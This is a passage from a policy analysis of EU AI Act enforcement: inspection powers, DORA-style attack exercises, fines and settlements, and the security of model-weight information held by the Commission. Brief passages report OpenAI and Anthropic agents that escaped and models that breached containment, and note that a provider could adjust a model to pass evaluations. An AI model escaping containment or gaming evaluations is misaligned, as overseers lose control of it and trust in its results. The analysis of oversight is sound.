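| DSA (Articles 37, 68 and 69) | Commission officials, with auditors or experts; also the platform's yearly auditors | Not for inspections; audits are planned | Not as a separate duty |
| DORA, critical technology suppliers (Articles 35–39) | An EU financial supervisor | Usually, unless notice would defeat the purpose | Officials examine it but do not attack it |
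| DORA, financial firms (Articles 26–27) | Testers engaged by the firm | A few managers know; the defenders do not | Yes, by attacking live systems |
| NIS2 (Articles 32–33) | National authorities and independent auditors | The directive does not require it | Yes, through audits and scans |

The inspection powers in competition law are the model for several of the others. Regulation 1/2003 (European Union, 2009) lets officials enter premises, examine and copy records, seal rooms and ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents. With a judge's approval, they can also search a manager's home if they reasonably suspect that it contains relevant business records. A company that refuses an inspection the Commission has ordered by decision risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover, and the police can help the officials get in. The Commission doesn't seize originals. It told the OECD that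 it selects and copies documents at the company's premises, typically with staff or lawyers present.

Separately from inspections, the Commission can formally interview people under competition law, the DMA and the DSA, but only if they consent. Questioning staff during an inspection is more useful, because the company can be fined for misleading answers.

Under the DMA, inspectors can also require access to a company's IT system and algorithms, and explanations of how they work, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)*. This power would be well suited to inspecting an AI provider. The DSA contains the same power, and Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* shows that it extends beyond the platform to certain other people and businesses that may have relevant information. If the AI Act had an equivalent provision, the AI Office could also look for evidence at a cloud host.

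In the earlier example, an engineer acting alone used an emergency account to restore a model's weights, and the company said it had since split the emergency password between two people. The AI Office can ask for the document that records this change. An inspector with the DMA's powers could also ask the engineer on duty to open the password store, and check whether it holds both halves of the password, which would let one person use the account alone.

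An on-site inspection would be a very good way to check a provider's security claim, but it would not test the system by attacking it. Competition inspectors mostly look for evidence of past conduct, such as an email agreeing on prices, whereas a security claim is about what an attacker could do.

The DSA's yearly audits have the same limitation. Under Article 37, a very large platform must pay an independent auditor to assess whether it complies with its duties, and must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. A similar audit of model providers would give the AI Office a regular outside check on whether, for example, access lists match the company's policy. The audit's quality would depend a good deal on the auditor, whom the company chooses and pays.

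### Banks have to let somebody attack them

DORA comes closest to requiring the test that the Code makes possible but does not require. Authorities identify the financial firms that are important and technically mature enough, and each must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, unless its authority changes the interval. "Threat-led" means the testers imitate attackers who might target that firm.

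A small group of managers at the bank plans the test and keeps it secret from the defenders. The authority approves the test's scope. Threat intelligence specialists study who might attack the bank and how, and a team of testers then spends at least 12 weeks trying to reach the bank's critical functions on live systems. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the test together. The bank sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the problems, and the authority issues an attestation that the test met the requirements.

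The regulator requires the test, approves its scope and sees the result, but its officials do not attack the bank themselves. This avoids much of the legal difficulty of ordering an unannounced attack under Article 92, because the company itself authorises the testers. The largest banks must use external testers, so they cannot give their own staff an easy test.

The DORA test also resembles an attack by the ten outside professionals the Code describes. A provider could adapt it by making decoy weights the target. The exercise would differ from a bank's, since banks have run such tests for years and the testers know what a payment system looks like. But a working procedure already exists, which weakens the objection that nobody could safely run an attack exercise on a live and valuable system.

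DORA already affects some companies that host AI models. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors can inspect these suppliers, but a flaw that let a technician copy an AI company's model weights would interest them mainly if it also endangered financial firms.

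### Can the AI Office inspect the product instead of the model?

In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office the power to carry out inspections, but for AI systems rather than models. The power mainly covers systems, such as ChatGPT, that are built on the developer's own model. The exceptions, listed in the European Commission's *Article 75*, include systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

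*Article 75a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows officials to enter the company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy data, question staff, and seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires. They must tell the national authority beforehand, but they do not have to warn the company. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary, and a judge must approve the entry if national law requires it.

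Article 75a also lets the AI Office order a company to retain data and documents. This would fill a gap in Article 91, which contains no duty to retain them.

Officials could not openly use an on-site inspection of ChatGPT to check who can copy the model's weights. Article 75a allows inspections for the tasks in its own section of the Act, which concerns AI systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left Articles 88 to 94, which cover models, unchanged. A court would probably infer that legislators who had just written a detailed inspection power for systems did not intend an unwritten one for models.

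A recital also says that where the new rules limit a power, the AI Office "may not circumvent" those limits by relying on a related general power. The recital is about powers over systems, but a provider would cite it against any attempt to extend those powers to models.

There is a better argument when an AI system has its own security duty. Suppose a provider sells a tool for screening job applicants, built on its own model. From 2 December 2027, the rules for high-risk systems will require the tool to resist outsiders who try to alter its behaviour. An inspector would then have good reason to ask who can change the weights. An administrator who can replace the weight files can usually read them too, so the same access list would also help show who can read the weights.

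The AI Office could probably use evidence from that inspection in a case about the model. Article 75a allows the Office to use what it collects only "for the purpose of this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including Article 55. Competition law is stricter, because it limits the use of information to the purpose for which officials acquired it.

The company could object that the inspection of the hiring tool was a pretext. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice annulled two competition inspections because the Commission had told its officials, before the first inspection, about a suspicion outside that inspection's stated purpose. The AI Office would need a genuine concern about the tool, and its officials could not search for unrelated documents about the model.

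Even this route is of limited use until the high-risk rules apply, because the duties that already apply to a chatbot, such as telling people they are talking to a machine, give officials little reason to examine server access. The inspection power also covers only the premises of the company concerned, so it would not normally extend to a data centre owned by an independent cloud host.

Google and Meta both develop AI models and run very large platforms, so the Commission could inspect them under the DSA. But a recital in the Omnibus says authorities may use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees. A provider with weak security would have little reason to agree.

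### Could a national cybersecurity authority go in?

NIS2 offers another way round the gap because it covers cloud services and data centres. National authorities can inspect larger companies in these sectors, order security audits, and scan their systems for known weaknesses. The company normally pays for a targeted audit by an independent body. Authorities can inspect essential entities, which include large cloud companies, without waiting for an incident or a suspicion.

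The directive covers the systems a company uses for its operations or services, and it treats a loss of confidentiality as a security incident. An authority could therefore examine controls that also protect model weights, such as administrator accounts, encryption and physical access to a data centre.

This works best when the provider also sells cloud services, as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral do. Mistral has launched its cloud service in France. It also covers cloud companies that host other developers' models. The AI Office cannot question those companies as hosts under Article 91.

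It is less clear whether NIS2 covers a company that only sells access to its models over the internet. The directive defines cloud computing broadly enough to include some software that customers use online, so a provider's API might qualify. A data centre that serves only its owner does not count as a data centre service, although the owner may still fall under the directive because of its other activities.

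For most cloud companies, the member state where the company has its main EU establishment is responsible. If a company makes its cybersecurity decisions outside the EU, for example in California, the directive uses other criteria, such as where in the EU it carries out its cybersecurity operations. One country's authority may therefore be responsible for a company with data centres in several others. Many member states also missed the October 2024 deadline for putting NIS2 into national law, which delayed its enforcement.

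The AI Office cannot simply ask a national authority to use its NIS2 powers to inspect a provider's compliance with Article 55. NIS2 aims to protect services and the people who rely on them, and its standard may be lower than what a model attractive to foreign spies needs. The directive also limits the confidential information exchanged with the Commission to what is necessary for applying NIS2.

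The simpler course is to ask the provider. If a national authority has audited the provider's servers, the provider will usually have the results, and the Commission can request them under Article 91 if they bear on the security of the provider's model. The AI Office would then have evidence from outsiders who had inspected the site, without inspecting it itself. If the audit was of an independent cloud host, access to the results would again depend on the provider's contract with the host.

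### Most of the doors are outside the EU

A more basic problem with an inspection power is that the leading American and Chinese companies develop their models mostly outside the EU and keep most of their weights there. An EU regulation cannot give Commission officials the authority to enter a building in Virginia by force. The Commission told the OECD that it can organise unannounced competition inspections in EU member states and, with the help of a partner authority, in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

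DORA addresses this limit explicitly. Under Springlex's *Article 36 Exercise of the powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022), supervisors first try to achieve their aims through the supplier's EU subsidiary or premises in the EU. If that is not enough, they can inspect premises elsewhere that the supplier uses to serve EU financial firms. *Article 36, Exercise Of The Powers Of The Lead Overseer* sets conditions for this, including that the supplier consents and that the foreign authority has been officially notified and does not object. If the inspection can't go ahead, the supervisors take the consequences into account in their recommendations, so a supplier that refuses may still face consequences.

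EU inspections could still have some use despite the territorial limit, because providers and their cloud partners also run models on servers in Europe, to answer customers faster or keep customers' data in the EU. A copy of the weights in a Frankfurt data centre is as valuable to a thief as the copy in Virginia. An inspector in Frankfurt could see how well the company protects that copy, but would learn little about the laboratory where researchers are training the next model.

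Officials inspecting a company's EU office may also be able to obtain files stored abroad. In 2024, the Commission inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies, and demanded employees' emails held on servers in China. The president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand. The ruling was only interim, however, and emails are easier to hand over than administrator access to a training cluster.

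Article 92 similarly lets the Commission require a provider to give evaluators an account on servers in Virginia without sending officials there. If an American company has an office in Dublin but no servers there, the AI Office would learn much more from remote access than from searching the premises.

### Should the EU add an inspection power?

The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers. A right to inspect model providers would be an obvious power to consider. The Commission could only propose it, however, and the European Parliament and the member states would have to change the law.

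The main argument for a power to inspect premises is that officials could choose the evidence themselves. Under Article 91, the provider decides who answers a request for information. During an inspection, officials could question the engineer who runs the storage cluster and check the records the same morning. They could also find a propped-open door or an unknown device plugged into a rack, which data exported from an access system would not reveal. Even if the AI Office rarely used the power, it might make providers more careful about what they write in a Model Report.

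The Commission can make a surprise visit to check a chatbot's labelling, but not to check the security of the model behind it. This difference is also hard to explain, because the theft of a very capable model could do far more harm than a missing label.

One argument against a new power is that the Commission has barely begun to use the ones it has. Brando Benifei similarly thinks the office lacks backing and resources, not powers. Christoph notes that the Commission's DSA team could draw on a larger staff and years of experience with competition law. The AI Office could borrow experienced inspectors from the competition department, but they would need security specialists with them to know which systems to examine.

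Inspection powers might also make providers less cooperative. Providers currently tell the AI Office some things voluntarily, and their lawyers would advise more caution if an informal conversation could lead to a raid. This risk is easy to exaggerate, since companies still talk to the Commission even though it can raid them under competition law. But it is more serious for the AI Office, which depends on providers to explain new technology.

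The power would also affect providers unevenly. Mistral has its headquarters and many of its engineers in France, so inspectors could see much of what matters there. At an American provider's European office, they might find salespeople, lawyers and a few researchers. The EU could reduce this imbalance by allowing inspections abroad with consent, as DORA does. It could go further and make market access depend on that consent, as it does in practice for many foreign medicine factories. But the AI Act has no approval system for models that could support such a rule.

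If legislators added only one power, requiring providers to commission attack exercises like those under DORA would probably do more for security than a right of entry. An inspection could show that both halves of a password were kept in the same place, but an attack exercise could test whether somebody could use them to take the weights. The requirement would cover a provider's servers in Virginia as well as those in Frankfurt, because the provider would authorise the testers itself and no European official would need to enter the building. The AI Office would still need to check that the exercise had been a serious one, and a right to question the testers would help more with that than a right to seal premises.

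## What can the AI Office do about weak security or a false claim?

When the AI Office has evidence that a provider's security claim is false, the Commission can fine the provider if its security is inadequate, if it gave a misleading answer to a request for information, or if it refused evaluators access to its model. But the Commission may have to evaluate the model before it can order the provider to improve its security.

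### What can the Commission fine?

Article 101, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets the Commission fine a provider that infringes the Act's relevant provisions or fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly, or withholds access for an evaluation.

| Failing | What the Commission must prove for a fine | Other remedies under Article 93 |
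|---|---|---|
| Inadequate security | The protection fell short of Article 55 | Improvements, probably only after a model evaluation; withdrawal from the market |
| Misleading answer | The answer was incorrect, incomplete or misleading | None aimed at the answer itself |
| Refusal of access | The Commission validly requested access and the provider did not give it | None that opens the provider's systems |

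Inadequate security is the hardest to prove, because neither the Act nor the Code defines "adequate". Even a successful theft would not be enough to prove it. In a 2023 case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a breach doesn't by itself prove that an organisation's security was inappropriate under EU data protection law. It also held that the agency had to show its measures were appropriate. The AI Act puts a similar burden only on providers that follow neither the Code nor a harmonised standard.

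A misleading answer is easier to prove than weak security because the Commission does not have to decide how good the security should have been. If a provider replies that no employee acting alone has ever exported weights, and its incident records include an instance where one did, the Commission can prove its case from the provider's own documents.

It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a provider for a false statement that the Commission did not request, such as one in a Model Report. The words "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" appear in the same clause as requests under Article 91, and courts tend to read penalty provisions narrowly. The AI Office could avoid the problem by using an Article 91 request to ask the provider to confirm that the security section of its Model Report is accurate and complete. A provider that confirmed a section containing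 a false claim would then have supplied incorrect information in response to a request.

For every failing, the Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In the earlier example of a storage cluster that nobody connected to the alert system, the employee who described the alerts believed the description was true. The Commission would argue that the company was negligent because nobody checked before answering. If the Court followed *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about data protection fines, the company could not defend itself by showing that its managers didn't know. It would have a much better defence if an attacker had used a flaw that no careful company could have found.

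### Can the Commission order a provider to improve its security?

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider. Since a provider that fails to comply risks a fine, such a request is in effect an order. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can request:

- appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- measures to reduce risk, if a model evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
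- that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The security duty is in Article 55, which this list does not mention. Article 53 concerns documentation, copyright and training data, and Article 54 concerns the representatives of non-EU providers. It is hard to argue that these articles include Article 55, because its duties apply "in addition to" theirs, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The legislators also named Article 55 when they meant to include it, as in Article 91, which covers documentation under "Articles 53 and 55" in the European Commission's text.

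The omission may be a mistake, or the legislators may have wanted the Commission to have evidence from an evaluation before it told a developer how to manage systemic risk. They did not change Article 93 when they amended the Act in July 2026. A court would probably apply the list as written, especially in a case about a fine.

The Commission would then need an evaluation before it could order better security, even if the provider's records contained clear evidence of weak security. It would have to consult the AI Board, request access and carry out the tests, which could take months. The evaluation would also have to raise serious concern about a systemic risk, so evaluators would need to show both that someone could steal the model and that it could do great harm once stolen. Smaller failings, such as a missed six-monthly check of access permissions, might never raise that level of concern.

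The Commission can evaluate a model's compliance only if the information it has received is insufficient. If a provider's own records prove that its security is weak, that information is arguably sufficient. To evaluate the model anyway, the Commission would have to justify the evaluation as an investigation of systemic risk.

The Commission could also fine the provider for infringing Article 55 without issuing the order. Its decision would have to explain why the security was inadequate, and a provider that changed nothing would risk a second fine. This is probably the most practical route for a clear failing, but it is slow, and the weakness may remain unfixed while the case continues.

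Withdrawal seems easier to order, because the text sets no condition for it except that measures must be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the text would allow the Commission to remove a model from the EU market over a weakness that it could not order the provider to repair. A court would probably want strong reasons for such a severe step. Withdrawal also does little to prevent theft, because the weights would still be on the provider's servers, perhaps outside the EU. It would be useful mainly as a threat to persuade the provider to repair the weakness.

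### Could a settlement achieve more?

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

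A settlement could include security commitments that the Commission probably cannot order. A provider facing a large fine might agree to have outside testers run an unannounced attack exercise every year, with the full results going to the AI Office. The Commission would have to describe the exercise as part of reducing a systemic risk, which seems reasonable if the provider must also fix any weaknesses the testers find.

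The weakness of this route is that the Commission may be unable to fine a provider for breaking its commitments. Article 101 mentions only failure to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, and a provider offers commitments itself. By contrast, the rules that the European Parliament and Council added for AI systems in 2026 explicitly allow fines for breaking binding commitments. The Commission could include dates and test results in the commitments so that it would notice a breach quickly, and reopen the original proceedings if there was one.

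### How large can the fine be?

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum is €15 million, because 3% would be only €6 million.

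Christoph estimates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The estimate assumes that the whole group's turnover counts, which Google might dispute because Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover.

Christoph also gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that withhold information or access, but those figures come from Article 99, not Article 101. Article 99 covers misleading answers to national authorities and, since the 2026 amendment, to the AI Office about AI systems. A company can therefore be fined up to 1% of its turnover for a false answer about a chatbot and up to 3% for one about the model behind it.

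The fine may be far below the maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as proportionality and any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code. It has been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026, so it probably cannot fine a provider for a weakness that the provider had fixed by then.

### How would a case proceed?

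The Commission's Implementing Regulation sets out the procedure for fines. The Commission first opens proceedings, which it can do whenever it has relevant conduct to examine. It has no deadline for opening or finishing them.

The European Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if it has initial evidence of an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Keeping a model off the market is only one example of these measures, so the Commission might also order a provider to move model weights off a server that hackers are known to be attacking.

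Uuk supported the power to order interim measures but said that limiting it to the period before proceedings open was arbitrary, because investigations of complex models take time and a serious risk may appear partway through. CCIA Europe questioned the power's legal basis, since the Act doesn't mention interim measures against model providers. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as a reason for a fine, unless the Commission also requested the measure under Article 93.

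If the investigation supports a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can then see the case file, subject to confidentiality rules, and has at least 21 days to reply. PPC Land reported that the draft had allowed 14 days. The reply can be at most 50 pages, excluding evidence in annexes, so a provider could attach its logs and test reports. The provider can also ask for more time before the deadline.

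The Commission then imposes a fine or closes the case. If the provider appeals, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years begin when it stops. Each request for information, request for access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. Suppose a provider gives a false answer on 1 October 2026. If the Commission does nothing, its power to fine the provider for that answer expires in October 2031. If it sends a new request about the matter in June 2030, it has until June 2035, and further steps could extend this to October 2036. These periods suit security cases because stolen weights may surface years after the theft.

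### Can the Commission charge a provider for every day it refuses?

Many regulators can impose periodic penalty payments, which grow each day until a company complies. These would be especially useful against a provider that refuses access, since it would have less reason to grant access after paying a single fine.

The Commission probably cannot impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. Article 101 gives it only the power to impose fines. That article mentions periodic payments once, in a sentence about how to set the amount, and the Implementing Regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits. Uuk pointed out that neither text sets the grounds, procedure or maximum for these payments, whereas the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act do. He asked the Commission to fill the gap in the Implementing Regulation, but the final version does not. It probably could not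 have done so, because an implementing act cannot add a penalty to the law it implements.

Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office can impose daily fines on companies whose AI systems it supervises. The maximum appears to be 5% of average daily turnover for each day, or almost €7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion. The Office can fine a company this way for refusing an inspection of a chatbot, for example, but not for refusing to give evaluators access to the model behind it.

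### The expected cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over their escaped agents. When Stanciuc summarised the report two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had not announced any proceedings.

Opening proceedings would show that the Commission was considering a fine, not that it had found an infringement. The Commission can already use its investigative powers, so opening proceedings would add little to them. The possible infringement, a failure of risk assessment, would also fall under Article 55, so the Commission would have the same difficulty ordering changes as it would over weak security.

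A case about a misleading answer could partly avoid the dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing, because it would depend on what the company told the Commission. But the company could still argue that the Commission had no right to ask about exempt research, and there is no public evidence that either company's reply was misleading.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents, but thought a recall unlikely.

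Fines could take years, if they come at all. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act within months of the Act's first duties taking effect, but imposed no fines in the first year. The Commission opened its case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later.

### Does the threat of a fine make claims more reliable?

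How strongly a fine deters a provider depends on the chance of detection as well as the size of the fine. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €50 billion could either repair a weakness for €100 million or hide it. If the Commission would impose the maximum fine of €1.5 billion, the expected fine is less than the cost of the repair when the chance of detection is below about 7%. If the Commission would realistically impose a tenth of the maximum, that threshold rises to about two-thirds.

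These figures are invented, and companies have other reasons to be honest. A theft would also hurt the provider, several employees would usually have to keep quiet about the lie, and a lawyer who signs a false answer takes a personal risk. But much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people, so a provider acting in its own interest may not protect the model well enough.

A case from competition law shows how a false technical claim can go unnoticed. In 2014, Facebook told the Commission, which was reviewing its purchase of WhatsApp, that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission then found that Facebook staff had known in 2014 that such matching was possible, and fined the company €110 million. The Commission discovered the problem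 because of the company's own public announcement, but an AI provider with an unmonitored storage cluster will probably never announce it.

The threat of a fine probably deters carelessness more than deliberate lies. Because negligence is enough to be fined, a company's lawyers have a reason to ask its engineers for proof before they send an answer, and someone may find the unmonitored cluster while gathering that proof. The lawyers also have a reason to keep answers vague, because a sentence such as "our controls are designed to prevent unauthorised copying" is very hard to prove false. This is another reason for the AI Office to ask precise questions.

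Article 101 also gives a provider little reason to admit a weakness. Article 99, on national fines, lists cooperation and voluntary disclosure among the factors for authorities to consider, but Article 101 does not. The Commission could still reward candour when it decides what fine is proportionate, and announcing this in advance would help.

The AI Office could raise its chance of detecting false claims with little effort by checking claims at random. Suppose a provider's reply contains 40 statements that records could disprove, and four are false. If officials demanded the records behind five randomly chosen statements, they would have a 43% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. The provider would not know which five they would choose, so it would have a reason to check all 40 before replying. Random checks would be much less useful for claims that only a test can settle.

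## Can the AI Office keep providers' security details safe?

The records that let an official check a security claim would also help someone steal the model. An access list exported from a provider's own systems can show that a Model Report is wrong, but it also identifies people a thief could bribe. If the AI Office asks the precise questions that verification requires, it will collect such records from several competing companies.

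### What a thief could learn in Brussels

Several rival developers have signed the Code, so the AI Office should receive a Model Report for each of their models with systemic risk. It also receives replies to its formal requests, which may reveal more. In its August 2026 requests, the Office asked what providers do with security recommendations from outsiders, and a full answer would include any recommendations the company has not yet acted on. In its October requests, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for every case in which their models had breached containment.

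A foreign intelligence service that wanted a leading model's weights could use the AI Office's files to compare the companies' security and attack the weakest company. Without the files, it would have to study each company separately and might get caught doing so.

| Document | Contents | Use to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | Security Goal | Shows which kinds of attacker the company has not prepared for |
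| Model Report | Measures planned for future models | Suggests which protections are missing today |
| Article 91 reply | Accounts that can read the weights | Shows whom to bribe, threaten or trick |
| Article 91 reply | Attack-exercise reports | Show which routes worked and which nobody tried |
| Article 91 reply | Incident records | May reveal a way round the controls, such as an emergency account |
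| Article 91 reply | Log settings | Show which transfers leave no trace, and how soon the company deletes its records |

A Model Report that stays as general as the Code allows would save a capable attacker perhaps a few weeks of research. A detailed Article 91 reply could save much more. Neither contains the model's weights, so the attacker would still have to break into the provider's systems to steal them. Some of the information also goes out of date quickly as staff leave and engineers fix flaws, though the layout of a large network changes more slowly.

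A model's weights would be far more valuable to a thief than its provider's security details. The Commission can demand access to the weights in a model evaluation, but it doesn't need its own copy, because evaluators can work on the provider's servers. If they did take a copy, the model could be stolen from the Commission as well as from the provider.

Hackers have already stolen company secrets from an EU regulator. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency disclosed a cyberattack in which intruders obtained documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for the approval of their COVID-19 vaccine. Some of the documents later appeared online.

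### Secrecy rules for officials and experts

The main protection is Article 78 of the AI Act. It covers trade secrets and "public and national security interests" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 78*), which would include the security details of a model that a hostile state could misuse. It also protects the Act's effective implementation, particularly for inspections, investigations and audits, so a provider cannot use confidentiality as a general reason to refuse information. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, everyone involved in applying the Act should respect confidentiality.

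Article 78(2), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their task, protect it with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures", and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. The Commission must therefore meet a standard about as vague as the one it enforces against providers, but providers have no power to test whether it does.

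The duty to delete may also not apply for years. The Commission has five years to fine a provider, and up to ten if it keeps taking investigative steps, so it could argue that it needs the evidence for that long. Unless it finds a discrepancy, it could reduce the danger by deleting each access list after checking it and keeping only a note of the result.

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union binds EU officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave their jobs. The European Commission extends this duty to the independent experts it appoints for evaluations. The duty discourages deliberate leaks but does not stop hackers.

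Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has information security protocols or access to someone else's. The expert must keep appropriate protocols in place throughout the appointment, and the Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information. The Implementing Regulation doesn't specify a minimum standard for these protocols. A university professor with a provider's network plan on a personal laptop would be a much easier target than the provider, so the Commission would be wise to require experts to use machines controlled by the Commission or the provider.

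When the scientific panel asks to see providers' documents, its request must describe how it will keep the information confidential, and the AI Office can refuse if it foresees risks to data security, according to Springflod's *Article 17 Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information*.

### Sending and storing the files

Under the Implementing Regulation, documents must normally be sent to the European Commission digitally with a qualified electronic signature. The signature shows who signed a document and whether anyone has altered it since, but it doesn't hide the contents. The regulation doesn't mention encryption, but the Commission may publish technical specifications that require it.

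Registered mail and hand delivery are allowed only when digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult, so a provider can't insist on submitting its network plan on paper. These rules may not cover every Article 91 reply, because the regulation deals with model evaluations and fining proceedings, and the Commission can send a request outside both.

The Commission keeps the files it receives on systems covered by Regulation 2023/2841, the cybersecurity law for EU institutions. The law requires each institution to manage its cybersecurity risks and to report significant incidents within 24 hours to CERT-EU, the institutions' shared cybersecurity service. A board drawn from the institutions monitors compliance and can issue warnings but cannot impose fines.

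There is no public sign that the Commission classifies Model Reports or Article 91 replies. Article 78 protects information that is already classified, but it doesn't make what providers send classified. The EU's classification rules cover information whose disclosure could harm the interests of the EU or its member states, and a list of unfixed security weaknesses at a leading AI company could plausibly qualify.

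Classifying such a list would bring stricter rules on how it is stored and who may read it. But readers need a security clearance for all except the lowest of the EU's four classification levels, and many of the outside experts would lack one. Classification would make most sense for the few documents that show an attacker how to get in, such as reports on attack exercises, and would be excessive for an ordinary access policy.

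### What intruders have reached so far

CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2026) counts nine significant incidents at EU bodies in 2025, down from 15 the year before. CERT-EU does not interpret the fall as a sign of better defences. Intruders exploited software vulnerabilities in seven of the nine cases and got in through a service provider in another. The report does not name the bodies, so it is unclear whether the Commission was among them.

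Espionage and gaining access for possible later use made up 38% of the malicious activity CERT-EU recorded against EU bodies and the organisations and software around them. When CERT-EU could link activity to a country, it was most often China, closely followed by Russia. Both countries would have reasons to want a leading American model.

The Commission has disclosed three intrusions in 2026. In January, attackers exploited flaws in Ivanti software to reach parts of the system that manages the Commission's mobile devices, according to Computing's *European Commission investigating breach of cloud systems*. Kovacs adds that they may have obtained personal information about some staff.

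The March intrusion is the best documented. CERT-EU (2026) found that on 19 March attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. They got it through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanning tool, which the Commission had received as a normal software update. The account supported the public europa.eu websites. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content, and an extortion group published it on 28 March.

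The stolen key also carried management rights that could have let the attackers into other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no indication that they had used those rights. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission's internal systems were not affected, according to Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026).

The third attack did affect internal applications. Martin (2026) reported in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the Commission detected it on 22 October and confirmed it four weeks later. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution and found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole. On 23 November, it confirmed that names and email addresses had leaked from EU Academy, a training website for people outside the institutions. Its spokesperson would not say whether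 the attack was under control, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026).

Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) reported that the Commission suspected a China-backed group, but the Commission has not publicly confirmed this. The News International's *China-linked hackers suspected in major EU Commission cyberattack* (2026), which summarizes that article, adds that the attackers seemed to be testing how deeply they could compromise the network. It also links all three incidents to China. That is doubtful, because CERT-EU traced the March intrusion to a compromise publicly attributed to the group TeamPCP, and Martin notes that officials have not linked the incidents.

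None of these accounts mentions the AI Office's files. Outsiders can also infer little from a website, a training platform and a phone management system about how well the Commission protects its case files, which it may keep on separate systems. But the October investigation was still open in late November, when the AI Office presumably held at least some of the information it had demanded from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies would have been entitled to ask where that information was stored.

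Providers would also want to hear quickly about any theft of their security details. A provider that knew someone had stolen its incident records could close the weak accounts they describe that same day. Article 78 contains no explicit duty to tell the provider, whereas a signatory whose weights are stolen has five days to tell the AI Office. The Commission could promise to notify providers within five days too, without any change to the law.

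### Turning off the provider's logs

During an evaluation, the European Commission may tell a provider to switch off logs that would show how the evaluators use the model, but only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

The power makes sense because a provider that could read the evaluators' questions could work out what the Commission suspects, and might adjust the model to give better answers. Some questions may also be dangerous in themselves, for example if they describe how to make a pathogen more infectious.

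But companies also use logs to detect intruders. Suppose a thief steals an evaluator's password and uses the account to copy the model's weights. The security team might notice from the logs that an account normally used for chemistry questions is moving hundreds of gigabytes. Without logs, it might see nothing, or mistake the theft for the evaluators' work.

The Commission's own breach in March shows the value of such records. The attackers added a new access key to an existing user's account to avoid detection. The security team noticed the intrusion five days later, from alerts about unusual use of Amazon's interfaces and abnormal network traffic. Without that monitoring, the Commission might have learned of the theft only when the extortion group published the data.

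Missing logs would also make it harder to establish who was at fault. If weights leaked during an evaluation, neither the provider nor the Commission could show whether the leak came through the Commission's account. The Commission would then find it difficult to justify fining the provider for inadequate security.

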